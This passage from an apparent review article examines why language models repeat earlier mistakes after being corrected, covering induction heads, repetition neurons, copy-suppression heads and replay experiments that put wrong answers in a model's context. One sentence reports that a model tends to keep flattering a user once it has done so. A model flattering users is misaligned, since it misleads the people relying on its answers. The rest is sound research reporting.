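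One transcript comes close to an apologize-then-repeat loop. The task was to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. OpenThinker3-1.5B correctly worked out that the four digits in even positions must add up to 18. It then set the last digit aside but still required the other three to add up to 18, which would make the last digit 0. The model wrote that this was a contradiction, started over, and reached the same contradiction about five more times.

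Pipis and colleagues cut the transcript off at the first contradiction and had both models continue it 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. An AI grader judged that the teacher fixed the mistake all 50 times and the student 19 times. Both had the same text in their context, so the difference must come from their weights. The context may still have mattered later. When the teacher took over after the student got stuck repeating sums, all five of the teacher's greedy continuations stayed in the loop. But this test involved a different step of the problem, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the repeated text.

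To study causes more directly, the researchers trained small networks to find a path through a diagram with five branches, only one of which led to the goal. The training examples moved forward 70% of the time and went back to the start 30% of the time. A network that can't tell which branch is right splits the 70% evenly among the five, giving each 14%. Going back, at 30%, is then the most probable single move, so greedy decoding keeps choosing it. Raising the temperature breaks the loop but doesn't teach the network the right branch. In a version of the task whose training examples also explored wrong branches, paths at a temperature of 1 averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

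In another version, all five branches were equally good guesses, but the networks still kept returning to the same ones. The top-ranked branch was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction, and the second-ranked branch was the same on 60%. Greedy decoding outputs only the top choice, so copying the last move would not explain why the second choice persisted. A repeated error that looks like copying can therefore come from a lasting bias in the weights, at least in a small network on an artificial task.

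Repetition in the context could still make a loop harder to escape. When Pipis and colleagues plotted two of OpenThinker's loops, the probability of the model's top token climbed toward 1 as each loop went on. They reproduced this in the small networks by making one training example in a thousand an endless loop between the start and the junction. After this training, the probability of going back rose toward 1 the longer a network had been looping.

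Bayes' rule predicts this. A normal example completes one round of the loop with a probability of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, while a looping example always does. Each round therefore multiplies the odds of a looping example by almost five, and after five rounds its probability has risen from about 1 in 1,000 to about 70%. A very rare pattern in the training data can dominate the model's predictions once the model's own output starts to resemble it.

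### What a correction would add

Nobody in these experiments tells the model that its text is wrong. Xu's sentences repeat with no objection between them, and the only remarks about contradictions come from the reasoning models themselves. The results are therefore relevant to the copy effect but don't measure the correction effect.

Theory doesn't settle whether a correction should make a mistake more or less likely to recur. In the example with the two sources, one error multiplied the odds that the source was confused rather than careful by 12. To cancel that, an objection and an apology would have to be 12 times as common after a careful source's slip as after a confused source's error. Whether they are depends on what usually follows "You're right, I apologize" in the model's training text. If people who write this mostly get the answer right the next time, a good predictor should make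 the old answer less likely than it was at the outset, but if they often repeat the mistake, it should predict the mistake again.

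## The parts of the network that copy earlier text

If copying from the context keeps an apologize-then-repeat loop going, the best-studied candidate for the part of the network that does the copying is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes it in detail. The induction head works with a simpler attention head in an earlier layer, the previous-token head.

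### How an induction head completes an old answer

In the date example, the chatbot's first reply was "There are 44 days from 3 March to 17 April." As the model processes this sentence, the previous-token head copies information about each token into the list of numbers for the next token. The list for "44" then records that the preceding token was "are", and the list for "days" records that the preceding token was "44".

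After the correction, the model writes "There are" in its second reply. The induction head compares the latest token, "are", with the records that the previous-token head left. The record at "44" matches, so the induction head gives that position a high attention weight and raises the score of "44", making it more likely to come next.

If the model writes "44", the same operation runs again. The record at "days" matches "44", so "days" becomes more likely, followed by "from", "3" and the rest of the sentence. The word "days" also appears in the correction, "March has 31 days", but an induction head can match several recent tokens at once, and "44 days" occurs only in the earlier attempt. Each copied word is used to find the next one, so the first words of a wrong answer can lead the model to repeat all of it. In Olsson and colleagues' example, "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", induction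 heads promote "sat on the mat".

The rule works for any tokens, whether the text is true or false. It can't promote the correct answer, 45, because that number doesn't appear in the context. Other parts of the network have to compute it, and their result competes with the copied "44". Even if the user writes "it's 45", this does little to change what a strictly literal induction head promotes, because the earlier "There are" is still followed by "44".

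Induction heads better explain how a repeated answer continues than how it begins. When the second reply starts, the nearest match is the marker that opens the chatbot's turn, which was followed by "There" in the first reply. The model writes an apology instead, so other influences outweigh copying at that point. Something has to bring the model back to "There are" before induction heads have a longer match.

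Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing them on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where knowledge from training can't help. At each token in the repeat, an induction head must attend to the token that came next the first time and raise that token's score. They studied 34 models and ran more than 50,000 ablations, experiments that switch off part of a network and measure the effect. They rate their evidence that induction heads help models learn from context as strong and causal for small models, but medium for large ones.

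*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tested whether such heads carry a particular word or only signal that something has repeated. In sentences where a name appears twice, the experiment replaced the information that certain heads took from the first mention with information about a different name, and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. The heads then promoted the substituted name, which is good evidence that they copy content.

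These heads are also relevant to the dispute over whether training text or the network causes repetition. Vera Zúñiga cites work by Aoyama and Wilcox (2026) showing that the frequency of repeated word pairs in training text determines whether induction heads form. Once the text contains enough repetition, models learn to copy early in training, and larger models learn it sooner, according to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026). A model's larger size is therefore no reason to expect it to lack a mechanism for copying.

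### What happens when researchers switch the copying parts off

Switching off induction heads badly damages a model's ability to pick up patterns from its context. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial sequences that they could predict only from earlier items in the same sequence. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova switched off a few induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%, to nearly random guessing.

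These experiments measure a useful skill that a model could have without getting stuck in loops. Hiraoka and Inui (2024) studied loops themselves in *Repetition Neurons*. They looked at neurons, the units of the feed-forward networks that process each position separately after attention has mixed in information from other positions. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models with roughly two to three billion parameters, then compared each neuron's average activity over the 30 tokens before the repetition began and the 30 tokens after. The neurons whose activity rose most, which they called repetition neurons, were most common in the final layer, with a smaller cluster in the middle layers.

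Hiraoka and Inui then set these neurons to zero at the point where 100 other texts began to repeat. This cut the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, so most of the repetition had other causes. In texts without repetition, boosting these neurons produced loops more often than boosting random neurons, though boosting random neurons also produced many. In one text about kitchen sinks, the model finished its current sentence after the boost and then copied sentences from before it. The neurons therefore seem to encourage copying of earlier text, not just of what the model is currently writing.

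Repetition neurons overlap only partly with induction heads. In Gemma-2B, both were common in two of the same regions, but induction heads peaked in layer 14 of 18 and repetition neurons in layer 18. In Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, their locations did not match well. Some early clusters of repetition neurons instead coincided with heads that attend to the earlier copy of the current token rather than the token after it.

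*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) reports experiments that removed both kinds of component from Llama-3.1-8B. The model saw ten labeled examples and then decided whether a new item followed a pattern, as "XHXH" does and "ZEWF" does not. The researchers measured recall, the share of patterned items that the model labeled correctly, on five such tasks. They also removed each kind of component separately while the model was generating repetitive text.

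| Parts removed | Fall in recall on patterned items | Effect on repetitive text |
|---|---|---|
| 250 repetition neurons in the middle layers | 2 to 7 percentage points | Less repetition |
| 250 repetition neurons in the last layers | 38 to 68 points | Up to 40% less repetition |
| The top 3% of induction heads (31 heads) | 53 to 77 points | Sharply less repetition |
| The 31 heads and the 250 neurons in the last layers | More than 90 points in three of the five tasks | Not tested |

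Doan and colleagues suggest that induction heads detect a repeated pattern and then activate repetition neurons, which enforce it. The result of disabling both doesn't establish this order. If the two worked strictly in sequence, disabling one should do as much damage as disabling both, so the extra damage could also mean that they contribute separately. The drops in recall may also overstate the loss of skill. With its induction heads disabled, the model labeled more of the unpatterned items correctly, which suggests that it had partly shifted toward answering "no pattern" to everything.

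The text-generation results are less clear, because removing randomly chosen heads also reduced repetition somewhat, and removing more than the top 3% of induction heads brought some of it back. The middle-layer neurons look like the most promising target because removing them did little harm elsewhere. On a translation test, removing them lowered BLEU, a standard quality score out of 100, by less than one point, while removing the late neurons lowered it by about 4 to 12 points.

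Disabling induction heads so that a network can no longer copy from earlier text might stop it from repeating the mistaken "44 days", but it might also stop the network from picking up the user's correction, "March has 31 days".

### One loop, two mechanisms

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, found signs that a model can produce the same repeated text in more than one way. They gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 ordinary sentences, and with greedy decoding the model fell into a loop in 82% of cases. They then wrote each looping passage twice in a new prompt, which led the model to produce the same loop by continuing an obvious pattern.

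After the ordinary sentences, the model gave the looping text a high probability from the first cycle. In the other condition, the probability was low with one copy in the context and rose steeply once there were two. Part of this difference arises because Mahaut and Franzon kept only ordinary sentences that had already led to loops under greedy decoding, so the looping text was bound to be fairly probable from the start.

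The differences between attention heads are more informative. For each head, the researchers estimated how strongly its output favored the token that would continue the loop over the most likely token that would break it. After ordinary sentences, nearly every head slightly favored continuing the loop, and one head in layer 8 favored it strongly, with a score of about 0.15. When the prompt already contained two copies, most heads scored close to zero and a few accounted for most of the effect. The head in layer 8 now favored breaking the loop, while a head in layer 10 that had had little effect after ordinary sentences rose to a score of about 0.15.

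Two other heads favored the loop in both conditions. After ordinary sentences, their contribution jumped only in the second cycle, once the context contained two copies. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that the first few repetitions may set off the copying mechanism. A loop could then start for one reason and continue for another. In the date example, a stored error might produce the first "44 days", and copying might help keep it there. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, because Pythia is a plain text predictor and nobody corrected it. The researchers also measured the heads' outputs without switching any heads off, so a head with a high score might not be needed for the loop.

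Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, made the stronger claim that loops arise when induction heads dominate the other heads. They defined "toxicity" as the induction heads' share of all heads' influence on the output. Their remedy divides each induction head's output by the logarithm of t + 2, where t is the number of generation steps so far. If induction heads have 80% of the influence, this reduces their share to about 46% after 100 steps.

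That reduction follows from the arithmetic and isn't evidence about what causes loops. The evidence comes from testing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a task that asks for a set number of repetitions. Wang and colleagues report that the adjusted model followed requests for up to 512 repetitions, while the original ran on uncontrollably. But when they compared different adjustments, the same method gave a result of only 118.9 for a target of 512. One of the researchers withdrew the paper in December 2025, so it offers little support for the idea that induction heads alone explain repetition.

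### Parts that work against copying

Networks also contain parts that counteract copying. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines attention head L10H7, near the end of GPT-2 Small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to favor "love" because it is already in the context. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the score for "love" as the next word, which leaves more probability for "war".

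This seems to be the head's main function. When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything L10H7 did except this mechanism, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. They also checked the network's weights and found that, for 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token made it one of the ten that the head suppressed most.

Suppression also makes ablation results harder to interpret, because switching off a head that copies strongly can have only a weak effect. With the copying head off, a suppression head has less to suppress, so the output changes by less than the copying head's original contribution. McDougall and colleagues measured this on sentences that end with a name from earlier in the sentence. After they removed the three main copying heads, L10H7 and one other suppression head accounted for 39% of the compensation by later parts of the network.

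Neurons that regulate the model's confidence in general can also counteract copying. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that change the entropy of the output, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. When a sequence appeared for the second time, the experimenters held one of these neurons at its average activity from the first time, and entropy fell by up to 70%. This suggests that the neuron's normal activity keeps the model from becoming even more certain that the sequence will repeat.

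All of these parts work even when the user has not corrected the model. L10H7 responds when the model confidently predicts a word already in the context, whether that word is right or wrong. An objection from the user might make the head suppress an old answer more strongly, but McDougall and colleagues studied ordinary web text and did not test this. They also could not say exactly when the head activates or how strongly. Its effect is limited, since GPT-2 models still fall into loops easily under greedy decoding.

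### Attention in long reasoning and long agent runs

Individual attention heads are harder to trace through thousands of tokens, so studies of long contexts mostly measure where attention goes overall. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of 700 problems that tend to make reasoning models loop, including long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of them and Claude Opus 4.1, in its thinking mode, on 4.7%. Every kind of model produced loops of repeated digits, but loops of whole statements occurred mostly in reasoning models. Statement loops appeared in 44.9% of the DeepSeek model's responses, but in less than 3% of responses from each of the ordinary instruction-trained models with public weights.

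In these reasoning models, attention formed a V shape across the context. It was high at the beginning, where the first few tokens attract attention almost regardless of their content, and high again over the last 128 tokens. Once the recent text became repetitive, it drew even more attention. Duan and colleagues argue that this creates a feedback loop, because each repetition fills more of the text that the model attends to most, which makes the next repetition more likely.

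The V shape also appears during normal reasoning, so it can't be enough to cause a loop. Duan and colleagues did not test whether altering the attention weights would break the loop. The explanation also fits short exchanges better than long ones. The whole date exchange would fit within 128 tokens, but a wrong answer is often much further back, for example when the user replies with a long explanation or the answer is a page of code.

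Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, measured attention to much older text. They studied agents in eight environments, including mazes and a shopping website, and found a diagonal pattern in which each token of a new reply tended to attend to tokens near the same position in earlier replies. As the context grew, the share of attention going to the agent's own earlier replies rose steadily, while the share going to the user's messages, which carry the feedback, stayed about the same.

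Copying would produce roughly this diagonal pattern. An induction head that reproduces an earlier reply word for word attends to that reply one position ahead of its place in the current one, which is within the five positions on either side that the measure covers. But agents often use a fixed layout, such as a line of reasoning followed by a command, and heads that track the layout would produce a diagonal too. The pattern appeared even when the replies were varied, which suggests that at least some of it comes from format. Wan and colleagues averaged all the heads in the final layer, so their figures don't distinguish copying from layout tracking.

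Attention weights show where a head takes information from, but not how that information affects the output. A head can lower the score of "44" while attending strongly to it, as L10H7 would. Wan and colleagues therefore say only that diagonal attention is "associated with" imitation. When they periodically cleared most of the history, diagonal attention fell by 7%, but some fall was expected because there were fewer old replies to attend to. They also trained a model to prefer the actions it chose with a shorter history, which reduced diagonal attention by more than 10%. Training changes many things in a network at once, so this result doesn't isolate attention as the cause of imitation either.

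### Old errors in new words

Most of the circuit evidence comes from models with between 70 million and 20 billion parameters, and from text that repeats exactly. Larger models may behave differently even if they contain the same parts. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) artificially activated patterns of internal activity that accompany repetition. GPT-2 Small then repeated itself more than the larger Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B did.

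Intervention studies can also overstate a component's role. Researchers often assign a head a role if removing it damages a behavior, its activity encodes the relevant information, and restoring that activity repairs the damage. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows that a head can pass all three tests and still fail a stricter one. Therefore, even if removing a head reduces looping, that doesn't prove the head's role is to cause loops.

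The repeated mistake is hardest to explain when the model restates it in new words, because induction heads seem to depend heavily on wording. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) examined heads in Llama2-7B that attended to a country name just before the model repeated it, and found that they responded most strongly when the surrounding phrases matched in form. Olsson and colleagues observed that some heads that copy literal text also match related words, and they proposed that this looser matching underlies much of what models learn from context. Their evidence for this in large models is mostly correlational.

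Inexact copying is easier to study in proteins, which contain many repeated segments with small mutations. *Induction Meets Biology* reports that models trained on protein sequences use largely the same mechanism for exact and approximate repeats. But a mutated segment shares most of its letters with the original, whereas "six weeks and two days" shares only the word "days" with "44 days".

Duan and colleagues come closest to observing a model repeat an idea. They averaged the network's final-layer activity over each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 groups by how similar these averages were. In one statement loop, the model cycled through the same few groups while its wording was still changing, and exact repetition began later. A detector based on this internal activity flagged 64% to 76% of statement loops in advance, depending on the model, but also falsely flagged 24% to 34%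 of normal responses.

Sentences can be grouped together because they share a style, as several beginning with "Wait, maybe" might be, so the grouping doesn't show that the model was carrying the same mistaken idea forward. When a chatbot rewrites a program but keeps its faulty method, it may be copying the method from earlier text or repeating a stored error. Researchers have not yet traced a circuit that would show which of these happens.

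## Experiments that put a wrong answer in the context

Replay experiments compare a model's answers with and without a wrong answer in the context. Researchers can use them to test for copying without finding the circuit that does it. Most of these experiments report accuracy, which measures the loop less directly than a repeat rate does, because accuracy can fall when the model makes new mistakes as well as when it repeats the old one.

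### A wrong draft beside a hard problem

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, made this comparison with 11 reasoning models on eight tasks. Four tasks were problem sets from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and HMMT mathematics contests. The others covered graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Redux), reasoning about code, and the Game of 24, a number puzzle. Because of the cost, the researchers tested three commercial models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, only on the contest problems.

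For each task, the researchers collected wrong solutions from the three models with public weights that did best on it, so the drafts contained the kind of mistake a capable model makes. A model might see its own draft or another model's. The researchers kept only questions that these three models had together answered correctly at least twice and incorrectly at least twice, which left 10 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024. The results describe borderline questions, where a wrong draft can lower accuracy the most, and the losses on an average question would probably be smaller.

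Each model was prompted to check the draft step by step, declare it correct or incorrect, and then write a full solution, reusing any sound ideas. Each model attempted each question 16 times. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the ten AIME problems from 2024. Its last two columns come from follow-up tests in which the model was told the draft was wrong or judged it wrong itself.

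| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Prompt calls the draft wrong | Model judges the draft wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 | 98.8 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 88.1 | – | – |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 76.9 | 93.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 25.0 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 48.8 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6 | 30.6 | 41.9 | 54.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 28.5 |

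GPT-OSS-20B, a small model whose weights OpenAI has published, lost two-thirds of its score. Its chance of getting at least one of five attempts right fell from 83% without a draft to 40% with a wrong one. The strongest models lost far less. GPT-5 dropped by about six points on the 2025 problems from each contest, and Gemini 3 Pro never lost more than four points on any set. The table covers only ten problems, so each one accounts for ten points and small differences between models mean little.

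Drafts with correct solutions generally raised scores, so although a longer prompt can distract a model whatever it contains, length can't be the main reason wrong drafts lowered them. A second wrong draft often lowered scores further. On the science questions, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 57.6% to 34.2% with one wrong draft and 23.3% with two. There were a few exceptions. For example, Qwen3-8B scored 21.9% on the 2024 HMMT problems without a draft and 27.0% with two wrong ones.

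More than two-thirds of GPT-OSS-20B's loss in accuracy on the AIME problems disappeared when Cheng and colleagues removed the instruction to check the draft but left the draft in place. The model then scored 41.3% instead of 17.5%. Even without the instruction, the draft lowered its score on the science questions from 47.0% to 26.7%. For Nemotron-32B and Qwen3-32B, removing the instruction made almost no difference on the AIME problems.

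In a separate test that looks more like a conversation, the researchers repeatedly gave GPT-OSS-20B its own latest answer as the next draft, and its accuracy slowly declined. When they instead had it solve each problem many times independently and took the most common answer, accuracy rose with the number of attempts.

### What the new solution takes from the old one

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to find out what the models were taking from the drafts. The player gets four whole numbers from 1 to 13 and must combine them with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number once. Any proposed solution can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and an operation wherever two branches meet.

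In an invented example, the numbers are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the draft gives the wrong answer 8 + 4 × (6 + 2), which is 40. The model then finds a correct solution, 8 + 4 × (6 − 2), which is 24.

```
Wrong draft (40)       New solution (24)

    +                      +
   / \                    / \
  8   ×                  8   ×
     / \                    / \
    4   +                  4   −
       / \                    / \
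      6   2                  6   2
```

The tree edit distance between two solutions is the smallest number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other, where each change inserts, deletes or relabels one number or operation. The distance here is 1, because only the lowest plus sign differs. Another correct solution, 8 × 6 ÷ (4 − 2), is six changes away from the draft.

The models' solutions were closer to the wrong draft when the models had seen it than when they had not. The prompt included a sentence allowing the models to reuse sound ideas, which might have caused this, but the difference remained when the researchers removed that sentence. It also remained when they showed the models two different wrong drafts.

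Repairing a nearly right attempt is often a good strategy, and in the example the solution closest to the draft is correct. But the models also solved fewer puzzles. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 76.3% to 32.9%, which suggests that staying close to the draft often kept them from a solution.

This is some of the best evidence that an earlier attempt can influence more than the final answer. It fits what happens when a chatbot rewrites a program but keeps its faulty method. Still, a solution to this puzzle is only a few symbols long, so a model that copied most of the symbols would also keep most of the tree. The test therefore can't fully separate copying an approach from copying its notation.

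### When the draft is marked as wrong

Telling models that the draft is wrong, which should help if they simply fail to notice the mistake, helped only some of them. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the prompt so that it repeatedly described the draft as incorrect and told the model not to copy its final answer. The warning recovered more than half of the accuracy Nemotron-32B had lost on the AIME problems and less than a third of what Qwen3-32B had lost. It didn't help GPT-OSS-20B, and GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 43.8% with an unmarked draft to 25.0% with the warning.

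The correction effect therefore seems to depend on both the model and the task. On the science questions, the same warning raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 35.7% to 44.1%, still below the 58.2% it scored without a draft. On MMLU-Redux, five of the six models tested did better with a marked draft than with no draft. Cheng and colleagues point out that this task relies more on knowledge than on reasoning. Part of the gain may simply come from the multiple-choice format, since a model that learns one of four options is wrong has only three left to consider.

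The researchers also analyzed the original runs in which the model had declared the draft incorrect. In those runs, GPT-OSS-20B still scored 28.5% on the AIME problems, compared with 51.9% without a draft. The model rejected the draft's answer in writing, then often failed to find the correct one, which is close to what happens after an apology. But the accuracy scores don't show how often its wrong answers matched the draft's.

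Nemotron-32B scored 93.3% in the runs where it had rejected the draft, higher than with no draft. The model was probably already reasoning well in the runs where it spotted the mistake, so the higher score doesn't show that seeing a wrong answer helped. The same selection should have raised GPT-OSS-20B's score, which makes its low score stronger evidence that the draft hurt it. On the Game of 24, GPT-OSS-20B did recover to its normal score when it had rejected the draft, but across models the new solutions generally remained closer in structure to the rejected drafts.

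### The same wrong answer, several times over

In *Pigeonholing* (June 2026), Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues come closer to measuring a repeat rate. They wrote a conversation in which the user asks a question and the model gives a wrong answer, repeated that exchange several times, and then had the user ask once more. Nobody says that the answer is wrong, so the experiment tests the copy effect and can't show how models respond to corrections.

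The clearest results come from seven models with two to nine billion parameters answering four-option GPQA questions. The researchers picked one of the three wrong options at random and put it in the history. They then counted how many of the new wrong answers matched the inserted one. If the models chose evenly among the wrong options, about a third would match. With two earlier wrong answers, between 45% and 87% did, depending on the model. With ten, between 75% and 99% did.

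Because the researchers chose the wrong option at random, a stored preference for that option can't explain such high figures. Accuracy also fell as earlier mistakes accumulated. In three of the smaller models, it dropped by 10% to 42% after one mistake and by 24% to 62% after five, across six multiple-choice tests.

The models' answers also became more consistent. Nam and colleagues had each model answer each of 50 questions 50 times and calculated the entropy of its choices, which is 2 bits if it picks all four options equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one. The average for Gemma-2-9B was 0.86 with an empty history, 0.20 after five earlier wrong answers and 0 after ten. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average fell from 1.16 with an empty history to 0.48 after ten. A user who asks such a model again and keeps getting the same answer therefore learns very little about whether it is right.

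The effect of repeating text in the context appears to have a limit. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) reports that as a claim appears more often, the model's internal state settles at a point that depends on the question. This matches the plateau that Xu and colleagues found for repeated sentences, and it would explain why, for some questions, the model does not adopt a wrong answer however often it appears.

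Nam and colleagues ran similar tests on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 43 problems about geometric shapes, accuracy fell by an average of 37% when the mistake appeared in the model's earlier replies and 39% when the user suggested it. On coding problems, it fell by 36% and 45%, respectively. The study's headline figures, about 38% for math and 40% for coding, average the two conditions.

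The coding figures come from 50 problems per model, all of which that model had already failed once. They are therefore a poor guide to how often a programmer would run into the effect, though the setup does resemble a programmer asking for a second try. The repeated question is less realistic, because people rarely ask the same thing six times without comment. A model might also reasonably treat the lack of objection as a sign that its answer was acceptable.

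Copying also occurs when the earlier answer is correct. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 working solutions to five coding problems and sampled 50 new attempts at each. On the first three problems, it had previously written 13, 3 and 27 different programs, and now it wrote one for each. The effect isn't uniform, since on the fifth problem the number rose from 8 to 16. But because the model copies correct answers as well as wrong ones, it seems to be following its context rather than favoring its mistakes in particular.

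*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) measured how often small coding models that had written a failing program wrote nearly the same program on a second attempt. This happened in 2% to 14% of new programs when the models started over without seeing the old one, and in 33% to 68% when they could see it. The first range gives a rough idea of how much repetition comes from the weights alone, and the rest comes from having the program in view. These figures are an upper estimate of repeated errors, because changing one character can be enough to fix a bug.

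The effect seems weaker for invented facts. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) kept a question fixed and varied what Llama 3.1 had done just before it. The model tended to continue its earlier behavior. This tendency was clear when it had refused a request or flattered the user, but weak when it had made something up. That fits the invented Acer links in Erdal's thesis, which could recur without any copying.

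### Mistakes on earlier questions

An earlier mistake can also make a model less accurate on a new question. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier totals so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

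Many models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when the history was fully correct, which shows that a long context alone lowers accuracy. Adding errors to the history lowered it further, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect after 100 correct turns, but they still got worse as the share of wrong totals in the history grew.

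The model can't repeat an old answer here, because each turn normally calls for a different total. Instead, it seems to pick up the habit of being wrong. The calculation with the careful and the confused source predicts this, and Sinha and colleagues likewise suggest that the model is producing the most likely continuation of an error-filled text. Alternatively, the model may be unsure whether to continue from the last total or work out a new one, because wrong totals no longer follow from the numbers before them. The experiment doesn't rule this out.

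Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, ran a simpler version with Qwen3-8B. The model processed a long series of records and numbered each one. Without interference, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised a single number in the history by ten. In all 20 runs, the count was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. This shows how one wrong value can persist for as long as the model relies on its own earlier output. It doesn't reveal a tendency to make errors, because adding one to the last number is a sensible way to count.

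*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that experiments on self-conditioning have no environment behind the text. A real agent's mistake may have deleted a file or changed a setting, and the agent then has to deal with that change as well as the record of the mistake in its context.

### Does thinking protect a model?

Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models in thinking mode did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whether the earlier totals were all correct or all wrong. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not prevent self-conditioning. The researchers suggest that training with rewards for correct answers may have made the thinking models less likely to continue a pattern. They also note that the software removes old reasoning from the history, and that the models' new reasoning did not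 refer to earlier answers.

This is hard to reconcile with *Contextual Drag*, where Qwen3 models in thinking mode lost about 24 or 25 points on the AIME problems after seeing one wrong draft. The instruction to check the draft doesn't explain the conflict, because removing it raised scores only from 41.3% to 43.8% for Qwen3-32B and from 30.6% to 31.9% for Qwen3-8B.

The results most likely differ because the two experiments give the model different reasons to use what is already in the context. In the adding task, the thinking models could answer without using their earlier answers, and apparently they did. In *Contextual Drag*, the draft addresses the same question the model has to solve, and the prompt asks the model to consider it even when it doesn't require a check. The draft is also a whole worked solution, so there is much more to copy than a single number. Adding two numbers is also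 easy for these models, while the contest problems were chosen because capable models often get them wrong.

If this is right, thinking helps most when the model can ignore its earlier answer. An apologize-then-repeat loop is more like the draft experiment, because the user asks about the same problem and points to the earlier answer. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, so this remains a guess.

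Other evidence also suggests that thinking offers limited protection. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) examined long answers whose parts could each be checked. The more mistakes a model had already made, the less likely it was to get the next part right. This held for reasoning models as well as ordinary ones. But the researchers did not insert the mistakes, so the pattern could also arise because harder problems cause more mistakes throughout an answer.

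### Answering too early

In ordinary chats, a wrong answer often enters the context because the user has not yet explained the whole problem. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated this in more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. They split complete instructions into pieces and revealed at most one piece per turn. In one example, the simulated user first asks how long it will take until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then explains over later turns how many snowballs Jay needs, how fast he makes them and how quickly they melt.

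Scores fell by an average of 39% when models received an instruction in pieces over several messages instead of all at once. When the same pieces were combined into a single message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording does not explain the drop. The two reasoning models tested, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the others.

In the coding and math tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the exchange averaged 30.9 out of 100, compared with 64.4 when the first attempt came in the last fifth. Laban and colleagues think that early attempts contain guesses about missing details, which the model fails to drop when the user supplies the real ones. However, the researchers did not control when the model first answered, and some problems may both prompt early attempts and be harder to solve.

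The length of the answers supports their explanation. In three of the four tasks where the researchers measured it, first attempts were about as long as answers to a complete instruction, but later attempts kept getting longer. Even programs that ended up correct were 27% longer than correct programs written in one go. Answers would probably grow like this if the models were patching old attempts instead of starting again.

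Replaying a conversation with the model's earlier replies changed can test whether those replies cause the trouble. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced the model's replies in recorded conversations with neutral text and kept the user's messages as they were. Results changed even when the neutral text was as long as the original replies, so the content of those replies mattered. The neutral text improved results on average but made them worse on code, perhaps because the model no longer had a program to build on.

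### The models of late 2026

No published study appears to have repeated the replays in *Contextual Drag*, *Pigeonholing* or *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* on the frontier models of late 2026. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were already fairly resistant to a single wrong draft, and their successors may be more so. This isn't certain, because larger models without thinking were no less prone to self-conditioning than smaller ones.

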